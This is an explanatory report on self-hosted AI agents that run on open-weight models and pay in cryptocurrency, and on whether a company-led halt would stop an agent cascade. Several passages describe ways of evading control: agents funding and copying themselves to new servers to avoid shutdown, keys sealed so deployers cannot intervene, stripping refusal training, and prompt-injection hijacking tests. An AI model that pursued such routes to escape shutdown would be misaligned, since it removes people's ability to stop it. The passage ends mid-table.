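# Self-hosted AI agents that no company can switch off, and whether they matter in a cascade

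## What would it mean for an AI agent to run beyond every company's control?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions such as searching the web, running code, sending messages and sometimes paying for things. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the university research initiative IC3, describes agents as usually built from a large language model that calls on tools such as scripts and outside programs. A typical agent depends on companies for nearly everything: one supplies the model, another the computer, and a third moves the money. Any of them can stop serving it. But an owner can also build an agent from parts that don't depend on a company's continued service, such as a downloaded model, the owner's own computer and a currency with no issuer. If agents started to fail or misbehave in large numbers, the obvious way to stop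 them would be for the companies that serve them to cut them off, but these self-hosted agents would keep running. How much that matters depends on what share of agents they make up and what they could do.

### The model and the money

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Inference means running the trained model on a new input to get an output, and it needs only the weights and suitable hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models to themselves and sell inference through an API, a connection over which one program sends requests to another. Customers send text and get an answer back, while the weights stay under the company's control. Developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. A self-hosted agent is one whose model runs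 on hardware that its operator controls.

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many independent computers keep in sync. Allen and colleagues compare it to a bulletin board where people can add messages but not take them down. To move an asset, its holder signs a message with a private key, which is a long secret number, and the network accepts the message if the signature matches the account. The holder doesn't have to give a name or get a bank's approval, which is what permissionless settlement means. A wallet is the software that stores the keys and signs with them, and a program can operate one as well as a person can.

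Bitcoin and ether (ETH, the native currency of the Ethereum blockchain) have no issuer and exist only as entries in such a record. A stablecoin is also recorded on a blockchain, but it tracks an ordinary currency, nearly always the dollar, and usually a company issues it and holds reserves against it. The two large ones are Circle's USDC and Tether's USDT.

### One purchase, through companies

Suppose an agent preparing an advertising campaign needs a summary of what people post about protein bars, and another agent sells such summaries for a few cents each. Most of this example comes from a demonstration described in The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* (2026), in which the marketing agency Hype gave an agent a budget and a sample campaign for a protein bar. The agent made nine payments to two sellers, one that supplied social-media research and one that supplied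 eight images.

The buying agent first has to decide what to buy. It sends the state of the campaign to a hosted model, which returns a decision. The model company can refuse by closing the account. OpenAI gave notice of a similar refusal in August 2026, when it told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool SpaceX had acquired, and proposed November 12 as the cutoff date. Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, and that within hours Anthropic said it would increase its own capacity there. When one provider refuses, customers move to another, so an agent would halt at this step only if every provider refused.

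The program that calls the model runs on a rented server, which the hosting company can shut down. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that no amount of money in the agent's wallet protects against this.

The agent then has to find a seller. Khaleej Times' *AI agents start spending real money, signalling new commerce shift* (2026) describes an event in Abu Dhabi in October 2026 where agents bought coffee from merchants and services from one another. Their makers connected them to a marketplace called XDC AI for this purpose. Whoever runs a registry or marketplace can remove a seller from it, and buyers who rely on the listing will no longer find that seller.

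Payment involves the most intermediaries. Under x402, a protocol for paying inside a web request, the seller's server returns a price and the buyer's agent repeats its request with a signed authorization attached. Hodge (2026) explains in *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for the analytics firm TRM Labs, that another service, the facilitator, then checks the authorization, submits it to the blockchain and pays the network's fee. So either the wallet company or the facilitator can refuse the payment. On a secondary network such as Base, which has ties to the exchange Coinbase, the operator that orders transactions (the sequencer) can also hold the payment back. In Mastercard's demonstration, Coinbase supplied the wallet infrastructure, Base recorded the settlement, and BVNK, a stablecoin firm that Mastercard bought in August, acted as the agent's wallet and processed the payments.

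The last company that can refuse is the stablecoin's issuer, and its refusal has the widest effect. After thieves stole some $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance on October 29, 2026, Circle froze about $1.1 billion in USDC, according to F-NEWS's *Nach dem Binance-Hack*. Whale Alert (2026), a service that tracks large transactions, logged a single freeze of 823 million USDC that same evening. Circle put the thieves' addresses on a blocklist in the token's code, which it could do without their private keys or devices. A transfer from a listed address fails even when the signature is valid.

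The model company, cloud host, registry, wallet company, facilitator, sequencer and issuer are each a chokepoint, a company that can stop an activity by refusing service. The selling agent also needs a model and a host, so a refusal on either the buyer's or the seller's side can end the trade.

### The same purchase without them

Now suppose both owners run their agents themselves. The weights are on a disk in the buyer's office, and inference happens there. The developer who published the weights can take down the download page or keep the next version private, but cannot recall existing copies. No cloud host is involved either. The owner can still switch the agent off, and an electricity supplier or internet provider can cut off the premises if it knows where the agent is running.

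The two agents already have each other's addresses and exchange messages directly, so they don't need a registry, though finding an unknown agent would be harder. Once they agree on a price, the buyer's agent signs a transfer in ether and sends it to the Ethereum network. Many operators run the computers that assemble transactions there, so if one leaves the transfer out, another can include it. But if the agent reaches the network through an RPC provider, a company that runs blockchain nodes and forwards other people's transactions, that company can refuse to forward the transfer.

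Some cryptocurrencies have no issuer that can freeze them. Adrian reports in *Bitget-Hack* that after a theft from the exchange Bitget in September 2026, Circle froze the USDC in one wallet and Tether froze the USDT about seven hours later, some $318,000 in total. Neither company could freeze the roughly 170 ETH in the same wallet. Courts face the same limit. *Stablecoins* (2026), a German market report, describes the freezing order that a court in Abu Dhabi made after the Binance theft. Binance's side served the order over the blockchain on about 26,000 wallet addresses, whose unknown holders may well ignore it. The order also named 18 companies that were to keep existing freezes in place, but the $1.42 billion in bitcoin listed in the court file had no issuer that the order could name.

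Ether is less useful when the seller's owner wants to pay rent, because the owner normally has to sell it on an exchange, and an exchange can block coins it holds for a customer. Allen and colleagues note that financial regulation has applied mainly where crypto is exchanged for ordinary money. An agent that spends its ether only with other agents never makes that exchange.

The second purchase is probably uncommon. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value settled through known x402 facilitators was in USDC. Prices in USDC are stable in dollar terms, while the dollar value of ether fluctuates. His data don't cover transfers that two agents make directly in ether, so the figure describes x402 and not all agent payments. Mixed cases probably matter more than either pure one. For example, Circle can stop a self-hosted agent with a local model from paying in USDC, but it can't stop the agent from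 running, and the agent may then find another way to pay.

### Acting, paying and staying on

Companies that sell wallets for agents often describe the result as autonomy. Allen and colleagues list this among the field's misconceptions because the word covers two unrelated things. AI researchers call a system autonomous when it acts on its own perception and learning rather than strictly following rules written in advance, which Allen and colleagues call intelligence autonomy. Blockchain developers call a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain, autonomous when outsiders cannot tamper with it, censor it or shut it down, which they call execution autonomy. A smart contract that pays out on a fixed date can have execution autonomy with no intelligence at all, while an excellent agent on a rented server has a good deal of intelligence autonomy and almost no execution autonomy.

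A cryptocurrency wallet lets an agent pay without a person approving each payment, though software can also do this through ordinary financial systems. The wallet does not make the model more capable or the server harder to switch off.

An agent can act without approval, hold money, or resist shutdown, and it can do any of these without the others. Hype's agent acted without approval in the sense that a person had agreed to the budget but not to each of the nine payments, yet companies were involved in every step. Holding money is even easier to arrange. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) lists ready-made toolkits for it, including Coinbase's AgentKit. Resistance to shutdown depends on where the program runs and who can access the machine, so holding money doesn't by itself make an agent hard to shut down.

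An agent with funds could rent a second server before somebody closes the first. Qu and colleagues base their account of "self-sovereign" agents on this possibility, but they put it at a separate level from self-funding because the agent must also copy itself and resume work elsewhere. An agent could also run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) reserves the word "sovereign" for agents that generate and seal their own keys in a TEE, so that even the person who deployed them cannot sign in their place. This protects the keys, but whoever operates the machine can still switch it off, and Allen and colleagues describe attacks in which the operator interrupts the program and rolls it back to an earlier state.

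"Beyond every company's control" is therefore a weaker claim than "unstoppable". The self-hosted agent in the second purchase has an owner who can switch it off immediately, and a court that locates the owner can order them to do so. But a halt addressed to companies does not apply to that owner.

### What a halt would leave running

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices move too far too fast. Allen and colleagues suggest a similar rule that would suspend an AI agent's permissions when its spending suddenly speeds up. Such a rule works if someone can enforce it. A platform can suspend an agent on its own servers, but according to the survey, no one can enforce the rule on decentralized infrastructure, and completed payments are final.

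The reason to halt agents would be a cascade, a chain of failures or forced actions in which each one triggers others. For example, one trading agent sells in a hurry, the price drops, the drop triggers other agents' selling rules, and their sales push the price down again. Cascades are a particular worry with AI because, according to Allen and colleagues, different models tend to fail in similar ways, and a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often defeats another's. Whether the chain dies out depends on how many further agents each failing agent brings down, known in contagion models as the reproduction number. A halt removes agents from the chain, but the ones it misses might still be enough to continue it.

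The unhalted share is the part of agent activity still running after every company able to refuse service has done so. A real halt would leave more running, at least for a while, because companies may not all refuse service, or do so at the same time. In the Bitget case, two issuers acted on the same address seven hours apart, and in the Cursor case, a competitor offered more capacity on the day of the announcement.

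But share of what? Total value is a product of three numbers: how many agents there are, how often each one pays, and how much it pays each time. Solana Compass' *Solana claims top spot on x402* quotes a 30-day snapshot of x402 from the summer of 2026, with 94,060 buyers, 75.41 million payments and $24.24 million. That comes to about 800 payments per buyer at 32 cents each. Now suppose that a tenth of all agents were self-hosted, and that each paid half as often as the others and a tenth as much each time. They would make up 10% of agents, about 5% of payments and roughly half of one percent of value. (The proportions are invented; nobody has measured them.)

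In real payment data, a network's share of payments can differ even more from its share of the money. Bitquery, a blockchain-data vendor, compared networks by the USDC payments they carried in August 2026, including transfers made by people. A halt on Base alone would have stopped 53.1% of the payments but only 1.4% of the dollars. A halt on Arbitrum alone, another secondary network on Ethereum, would have stopped 1.9% of the payments and 90% of the dollars.

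| Measure | What it is good for | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | How far a failure can spread from one agent to the next | One operator can run many addresses, and a plain script can pass for an agent |
| Number of payments | Load on networks and on the staff who monitor them | Thousands of payments may add up to a few dollars |
| Value | Possible losses and pressure on prices | A few large transfers by people can swamp everything else |

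The count of agents is the least reliable of the three. Base has claimed more than 480,000 agents on x402, a figure repeated in crypto.news' *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*. Hodge points out that a scheduled script and an agent leave the same record on a blockchain, and could attribute only 0.6% to 7.5% of the value of likely x402 commerce to agents. Value is the better default for estimating how much damage the share that keeps running could do, though the number of agents may matter more for how a failure spreads.

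None of the three gives a good view of self-hosted agents. iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026) reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis traced 88.1% of the AI inference payments it could locate to the United States and 0.1% to China. Eric Jardine, the firm's head of research, suggested this may be because Chinese developers run open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own infrastructure. If he is right, some of the agents hardest to halt are also missing from the payment data, because an agent that does its own inference doesn't need to buy it.

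## Can open-weight models on local hardware do the work that hosted models do?

Open-weight models on local hardware can probably do short jobs, such as choosing a seller and buying a summary of social-media posts. The best open-weight models are about as capable as the best hosted ones were two to eight months earlier, depending on who measures and how. But those open-weight models need a server with hundreds of gigabytes of fast memory. Models that fit on a laptop are further behind, and even the largest open-weight models do much worse than hosted ones on some long tasks.

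### The lag, and why estimates of it differ

The best open-weight model lagged the leading model by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Epoch combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score per model. For each day in that period, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test was lenient, because an open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

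The AI researcher Raschka (2026) gives a newer estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its score of 337 matched a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

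Both methods measure the age of the hosted model that an open-weight model has just matched, not how long open-weight developers will need to match today's best. Claude Fable 5.2 already stood at 368 on Raschka's index. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests the lag could grow to nine months because of tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and stronger defenses against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. This forecast is based largely on press reports, and nobody has yet measured a lag of that size for the newest models.

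The indexes may still understate the gap. Epoch's reasons are that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that companies don't always release their most capable models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has an example of the first. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a tool in another programming language, the scores were 41.7% and 78.0%.

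Tuning can't be the whole explanation, though. On a public set of difficult hacking puzzles that CAISI also ran, the scores were 39.3% and 70.5%, nearly as far apart as on the private test. The gap probably varies between tests partly because some are harder than others. When every model scores above 95%, as on CAISI's school mathematics tests, there is little room for a gap. Overall, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, a model six months older. In a separate evaluation, CAISI put another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind.

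### Longer tasks

An agent has to carry out many steps in a row, and some of the most detailed evidence on how well open-weight models do this comes from hacking tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares performance on short and long tasks. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models from four months earlier. On the main long task, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

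Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, got further. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable hosted models finished in six and seven. The lag on cyber tasks hasn't clearly shrunk since. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places the newer GLM-5.3 where hosted models stood six to seven months earlier.

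AISI's results measure hacking, which is a different task from buying and selling, and AISI warns against using them to draw conclusions about other abilities. Open-weight models compare better with hosted ones on other agent tests. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 came close to the leading hosted models on several of these tests and came out ahead on some. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic's customers pay for. The evidence conflicts even for a single model. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that Kimi K3 ranks tenth on one index of practical agent work but often first on benchmarks of long-running agents.

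RedMonk argues that the lag matters less than whether a model is good enough to be useful. It uses the Claude and ChatGPT models of November 2025 as a rough threshold, and judges that open-weight models reached that level by April 2026, or by July at the latest. This seems the better standard for routine purchases, because a model that can buy a batch of images today will still be able to buy them when hosted models have improved. Bargaining and trading are different, because an agent does worse when the opposing agent improves, so a self-hosted agent that handles purchases adequately could still lose money trading.

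An agent with money also has to read messages from strangers, which exposes it to hijacking. Text planted in a message or document can get the agent to follow an attacker's instructions. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none worked. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American hosted ones.

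### What fits on which machine

Memory is the main limit on what an owner can run. A model's size is its number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and the memory they take up depends on how many bits the computer uses for each:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 30 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each needs about 15 GB of memory. Mistral Large 4, with 1.05 trillion parameters, needs about 525 GB at the same precision. The machine also needs memory for the text the model is processing, which can add many gigabytes when an agent has a long history.

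Developers often use 16 bits per parameter, and owners shrink the model by rounding the parameters to fewer bits, which is called quantization. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits and reproduced some of the developer's published scores to check that rounding had not significantly hurt performance. Rounding to 4 bits halves the memory again but can reduce accuracy, so a local copy may perform slightly below the model's benchmark scores.

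Most of the largest open-weight models are mixtures of experts. Much of the network is divided into blocks called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 16 of its 896 experts per token, according to gmagazine. The machine still has to keep all 896 available, because the next token may need a different set, and the set can't be known until the router picks it.

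A mixture-of-experts design saves time because the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. According to Kimchi, a company blog, DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 142 GB, but the machine reads only about 6.5 GB per token. A machine that reads 250 GB a second from memory could then produce at most 38 tokens a second, compared with fewer than two if the model used all its parameters every time. If the owner kept the experts on a disk that reads 5 GB a second, a single token could take more than a second.

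The table applies the formula to five models. For the first four, the last column compares scores in Epoch's table. For Kimi K3, it is based on Raschka's finding that the model was 95 days behind when its weights were released in July 2026.

| Machine | Model | Memory at 4 bits | Hosted models had reached this level by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop with 32 GB | Qwen 3.5 Flash, 35 billion parameters | 17.5 GB | April 2025 |
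| Workstation with 128 GB | gpt-oss-120b, about 120 billion | 60 GB | January 2025 |
| Workstation with 256 GB | Qwen3-235B, 235 billion | 118 GB | April 2025 |
| Server with eight Nvidia H200 chips (1,128 GB) | Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion | 500 GB | November 2025 |
| Two such servers | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | April 2026 |

The dates are approximate, since Epoch's margins of error span about ten points and the models differ in age. Qwen 3.5 Flash was at least ten months behind when it came out in February 2026, and Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when it came out that April. Small models are improving quickly. Qwen 3.5 Flash scores four points higher than gpt-oss-120b, which is half a year older and more than three times the size. Alibaba, Qwen's developer, has since published a Qwen 3.8 model with 27 billion parameters that would need only 13.5 GB, so a laptop owner can probably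 do better now than the first row suggests.

Most individuals still don't have the hardware to run open-weight models that are within a few months of the frontier. @IT describes running Kimi K3 locally as impractical. A company with its own server room could do it, but it would also have an address, staff and bank accounts, so it could be found and pressured to switch an agent off.

### The price of a local token

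Hosted open-weight models are cheap. Kimchi lists DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.28 per million output tokens. AISI estimated that one attempt at its 32-step attack, using up to 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, all at the developers' advertised prices.

A local machine has to compete with that. Suppose it costs $3,000 and lasts three years, produces 50 tokens a second, draws 300 watts when working and 50 when idle, and runs on electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. These are illustrative round numbers. If it worked day and night, it would produce about 1.6 billion tokens a year, and a million tokens would cost 25 cents in electricity and 63 cents in hardware, or 88 cents in total. If it worked only 5% of the time, a million tokens would cost nearly $14, mostly because the same hardware cost would be spread over far fewer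 tokens.

Agents that make small purchases are probably nearer the second case. The average x402 buyer in the summer snapshot made about 800 payments in 30 days. If each payment took 10,000 output tokens, which is a guess, the agent would need 8 million tokens a month. The hosted model would cost about $2.24 and the local machine about $90. The local machine would also have to run a weaker model, because it couldn't hold DeepSeek V4 Flash.

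Hosting companies can charge so little because they keep their chips busy by processing many customers' requests together. Each pass through the weights then produces tokens for all of them. An owner who runs several agents on one machine gets some of the same benefit. Someone who already has a suitable computer for other reasons pays only for the extra electricity, which in this example costs about the same as the hosted price.

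So cost won't stop a determined owner, but it gives everyone else a reason to use a hosted model. Owners who self-host presumably want something besides cheap tokens, such as privacy or a model that no company can refuse them. Refusals do happen in ordinary business. @IT describes how Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing models, asked hosted frontier models for help during a cyberattack. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, so Hugging Face used a GLM model instead.

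### Open-weight is not the same as self-hosted

Anyone may run an open-weight model, but most users seem to let a company run it for them. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts such models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. They say this is twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March 2026, though the Fireworks figure is from some months later and the comparison leaves out ChatGPT. As another sign of growth, @IT reports that Chinese models' share of the tokens used by businesses on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. Not every Chinese model is open-weight, but nearly all of the largest and most capable open-weight models are Chinese.

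All of these tokens pass through companies that can refuse service. An agent that uses Kimi K3 through Fireworks doesn't need Moonshot's permission, but it still needs a hosting company's. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on rented cloud servers, so Z.ai couldn't have interfered, but the cloud company could have.

Neither hosted token counts nor OpenRouter's data cover models running on private machines. A researcher can look for those machines with an internet scan, which sends a request to many addresses and records which ones answer like a model server. But a scan finds only servers that accept connections from outside. It misses models that run on the same computer as their agent and are never exposed to the internet, and many others behind home routers or company firewalls. A scan also picks up rented cloud machines, abandoned tests and decoys that security researchers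 set up to attract attackers, and it may count one machine several times when its address changes. Even a genuine server may have no agent attached, let alone one that spends money. The resulting count is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of self-hosted agents.

Download counts have a similar problem, since one company may download the same model hundreds of times and a single downloaded copy can end up on many machines. The remaining evidence is indirect, such as China's tiny share of the inference payments that Chainalysis traced.

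### What a developer can still do after release

A developer cannot recall weights it has released. According to AISI, it also permanently loses the ability to monitor how people use the model, ban a user or withdraw the model from service. People who have the weights can remove the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. CAISI did not attempt this in its tests but describes it as a known weakness of all open-weight models.

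The developer also can't repair copies of an open-weight model that other people run. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in its hosted model can change the model for every customer at once, but with an open-weight model it can only publish a corrected version and hope that owners install it. This matters in a cascade because thousands of agents running the same weights share the same flaw, and no company can patch them all.

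The developer still controls the next version. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but not those of their successor, Muse Spark. @IT reports that the wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights has generally grown longer, and that the reasons have shifted from safety reviews to business decisions. During that wait, the model is available only as a hosted service. For example, Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27.

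Developers can also use licenses to control their models. Moonshot tightened its terms between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Alibaba released its 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 model under a permissive license but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights at all, so it is unclear how enforceable these terms are. A hosting company still has to take them seriously because a developer can sue it, while the anonymous owner of a self-hosted agent faces much less legal risk.

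Governments and download sites can make new copies harder to get. In late July the White House suggested that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models, and 235 companies soon signed a letter against restrictions on open models. Such a ban would mainly affect hosts and businesses that operate openly. Hugging Face and any other site that carries a model could delete its page, but people who already had the file could still share it directly.

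An owner cut off from new versions keeps a model that works as well as before, but it falls further behind as hosted models improve. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind hosted models when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed and its weights hadn't changed.

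## How can agents find, message and pay each other without a company in between?

An agent that runs its own model still has to find a seller, send it a request and pay, and it can do all three without a company. Messages and small payments work tolerably well this way, but finding a trustworthy stranger doesn't, because open registries list anyone who registers and their ratings are easy to fake. An agent that avoids companies also gives up refunds and credit, although agents that pay in stablecoins through companies have mostly given those up too.

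### Finding a seller

Agents commonly advertise with an agent card, a short file that lists what an agent can do and where to reach it. The card is part of Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google. A seller can publish its card on a website. For buyers that don't know the website, A2A's *Agent Discovery* suggests catalogs called registries, though as of 2025 the protocol did not define a standard way to query one. The buyer's owner can also enter a known seller's card by hand, which avoids relying on a registry whose operator could remove the seller.

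ERC-8004 is a standard for catalogs stored on a blockchain, where no company can edit them. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026. An owner registers an agent by sending a transaction to a smart contract, which gives the agent a number and records a pointer to a file much like an agent card. The file can list the agent's services and payment address.

Nobody can delete the entry, but the file may be less durable. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. On BNB Smart Chain, 81% of entries contained the whole file, which made it as permanent as the entry. On Base, 27% of entries pointed to an ordinary web address, where a hosting company could take the file down.

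### Why the registry can't vouch for its entries

A smart contract can check that a registration comes from the holder of a particular key, but it can't test the agent's work, for example by ordering a summary of social-media posts and judging its quality. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* acknowledges that it cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work or are harmless. An entry therefore proves only that the holder of a particular key made the claims in it. A returning buyer can still use the entry to confirm that the same key is behind the agent as last time.

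Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registrations, many of them empty or made from templates. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file that listed at least one service, and the listed services may not work.

The standard has two further registries to help buyers judge these claims. One is for independent checks of an agent's work, but Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of it. The other collects ratings. An agent's owner can't rate the agent from their own address, but can create many others and rate it from those, which is known as a Sybil attack. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as coordinated. Removing those reviewers' ratings left 86.8% of the rated agents on Base with none. Faking or ruining a reputation cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter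 of a cent on Base.

A simple average makes this worse. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one more rating *v* changes the average to

(*n* × *m* + *v*) ÷ (*n* + 1)

The contract sets almost no limit on *v*. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

ERC-8004 anticipates fake reviewers. Its contract won't calculate an average until the buyer specifies which reviewers to count, and the standard also anticipates that other services will emerge to rate the reviewers. But a new buyer doesn't know which reviewers to trust, and a service that tells it becomes an intermediary. Allen and colleagues make the same objection, that many practical fixes for reputation systems amount to appointing trusted authorities.

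Another approach is to limit what a buyer can lose. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a buyer who decides to pay based only on a public score may risk any amount, because the score doesn't limit the payment. It proposes a network in which agents set limits on how far they trust one another. An attacker can add any number of false identities without raising the total that honest agents are willing to risk on them. A newcomer with no connections would presumably have to start with very small sales.

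### Getting a message through

Agents usually exchange messages as ordinary web requests, so the seller needs a server that strangers can reach. They can reach a rented server by default, but a computer in a home or small office usually sits behind a router that blocks incoming connections unless a machine inside has requested them.

Peer-to-peer software gets around this with hole punching. Both agents first connect outward to a third computer, called a relay, and exchange their network addresses through it. They then contact each other at the same moment, so each router treats the other agent's message as a reply and lets it in. *Large-Scale Measurement of NAT Traversal for the Decentralized Web* (2026) found that about 70% of attempts succeeded on IPFS, a file-sharing network built with a toolkit called libp2p. The success rate barely depended on where the relay was. When hole punching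 fails, the agents have to keep sending messages through a relay, which is slower and leaves them dependent on the relay's operator.

Nostr sends every message through relays, which anyone can run. An agent signs each message with its private key and sends copies to several relays. The recipient can collect the message from any of them, so the two don't have to be online at the same time. A relay's operator can't alter a signed message without the recipient noticing, but can drop it and deny having received it.

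Sending copies to several relays reduces this risk. *NostrAgent* (2026), a design for agents that communicate over Nostr and pay in bitcoin, gives the chance of permanently losing a message as (1 − *p*)^*R*, where *p* is the reliability of each relay and *R* is the number of relays. With three relays, each 99% reliable, the chance is one in a million. This assumes that the relays fail independently. If all three were on the same cloud company's servers, one outage could lose every copy. Nostr also lets observers work out which agents have vouched for which others.

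There is little evidence of agents trading over either network. The libp2p measurement covers file sharing, and only one of NostrAgent's 17 practical tests used public relays. Most agents probably have no reason to switch, since A2A and x402 already work over the ordinary web.

### An x402 payment, step by step

Coinbase introduced x402 in May 2025. The name comes from 402, a code that the web's designers set aside in the 1990s to mean "payment required". Suppose that the buyer's agent wants a summary of social-media posts that costs three cents in USDC, on the Base network. According to x402's *Facilitator*, the project's own documentation, the exchange runs as follows:

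1. The buyer's agent requests the summary from the seller's server.
2. The server replies with the code 402 and its terms, which include the price, the currency, the network and the address to pay.
3. The buyer's agent signs an authorization to move three cents to that address and repeats its request with the authorization attached.
4. The server sends the authorization to a facilitator, which checks the signature, the amount and the buyer's balance.
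5. The server prepares the summary.
6. The facilitator submits the authorization to Base and pays the network fee. Base's sequencer puts the transaction in order, and the USDC contract moves the money unless Circle, the issuer, has blocked one of the addresses.
7. The server delivers the summary with a record of the payment.

The buyer needs a wallet but no account with the seller. The authorization expires quickly. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample payment with an authorization valid for 106 seconds.

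The facilitator never holds the money and is the easiest of the three companies to replace. The seller's server can check and submit the authorization itself. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) explains that anyone who has the authorization can submit it, because the signature already fixes the amount and the recipient. But few sellers have a second route ready. Wang and colleagues found that more than 93% of servers used a single facilitator in late 2025, and Coinbase's was by far the largest. Cloudflare, a large web-infrastructure company, also uses Coinbase's facilitator in all its examples for developers. Even if the facilitator is replaced, an agent still depends on the sequencer and the issuer.

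The seller takes a small risk between steps 4 and 6, because it does the work before it is paid. Wang and colleagues found that 1.99% of the x402 transactions submitted on Base failed, most often because someone had already used or canceled the authorization. More than half of the failures came from 57 senders, so the rate for an ordinary sale is probably lower. A cautious seller can wait for settlement before delivering.

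### Paying directly or through a channel

An agent that pays in ether on Ethereum avoids the facilitator, sequencer and issuer, but has to pay the network fee itself. The fee depends on how much computation the transaction requires (measured in units of gas) and on the price per unit. A plain transfer uses 21,000 units. At a price of one billionth of an ether per unit, with ether at $3,000, the fee is

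21,000 × 0.000000001 × $3,000 = $0.063

The buyer would pay about six cents in fees to send three cents. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds and takes around 13 minutes to make it practically irreversible, though a seller might not wait that long before delivering a three-cent summary.

Base is much cheaper, at about 0.16 cents per x402 transaction, calculated from the totals Wang and colleagues report. But transfers there depend on a sequencer, and even that fee is too high for payments of a fraction of a cent. For those, Circle offers to collect many signed authorizations and settle them together, which brings in a company again.

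A payment channel can also combine many small payments without a company. Lightning is a network of such channels for bitcoin. Two agents open a channel by locking some bitcoin in a shared address on the blockchain, say $10 worth from the buyer. For each three-cent payment, they both sign a new statement of how the $10 is divided. They can do this more than 300 times, in about a second each time, and the blockchain records only the opening and closing of the channel. If one of them tries to close it with an outdated statement, the other can claim the whole balance, provided it notices in time.

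Agents that don't share a channel can pay each other through other people's channels. Every channel along the route must have enough money on the sending side, so larger payments are harder to route. Waugh and Holz (2020), in *An empirical study of availability and reliability properties*, tried to reach nearly every node on Lightning and succeeded with at most about a third of them. The network has changed a great deal since then, so that figure may not hold today. Channels still need money on the sending side, though, so new sellers can't receive anything until someone has locked up money on the other side of a channel with them. Many get a company to do this.

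| | x402 in USDC on Base | Ether on Ethereum | Lightning |
|---|---|---|---|
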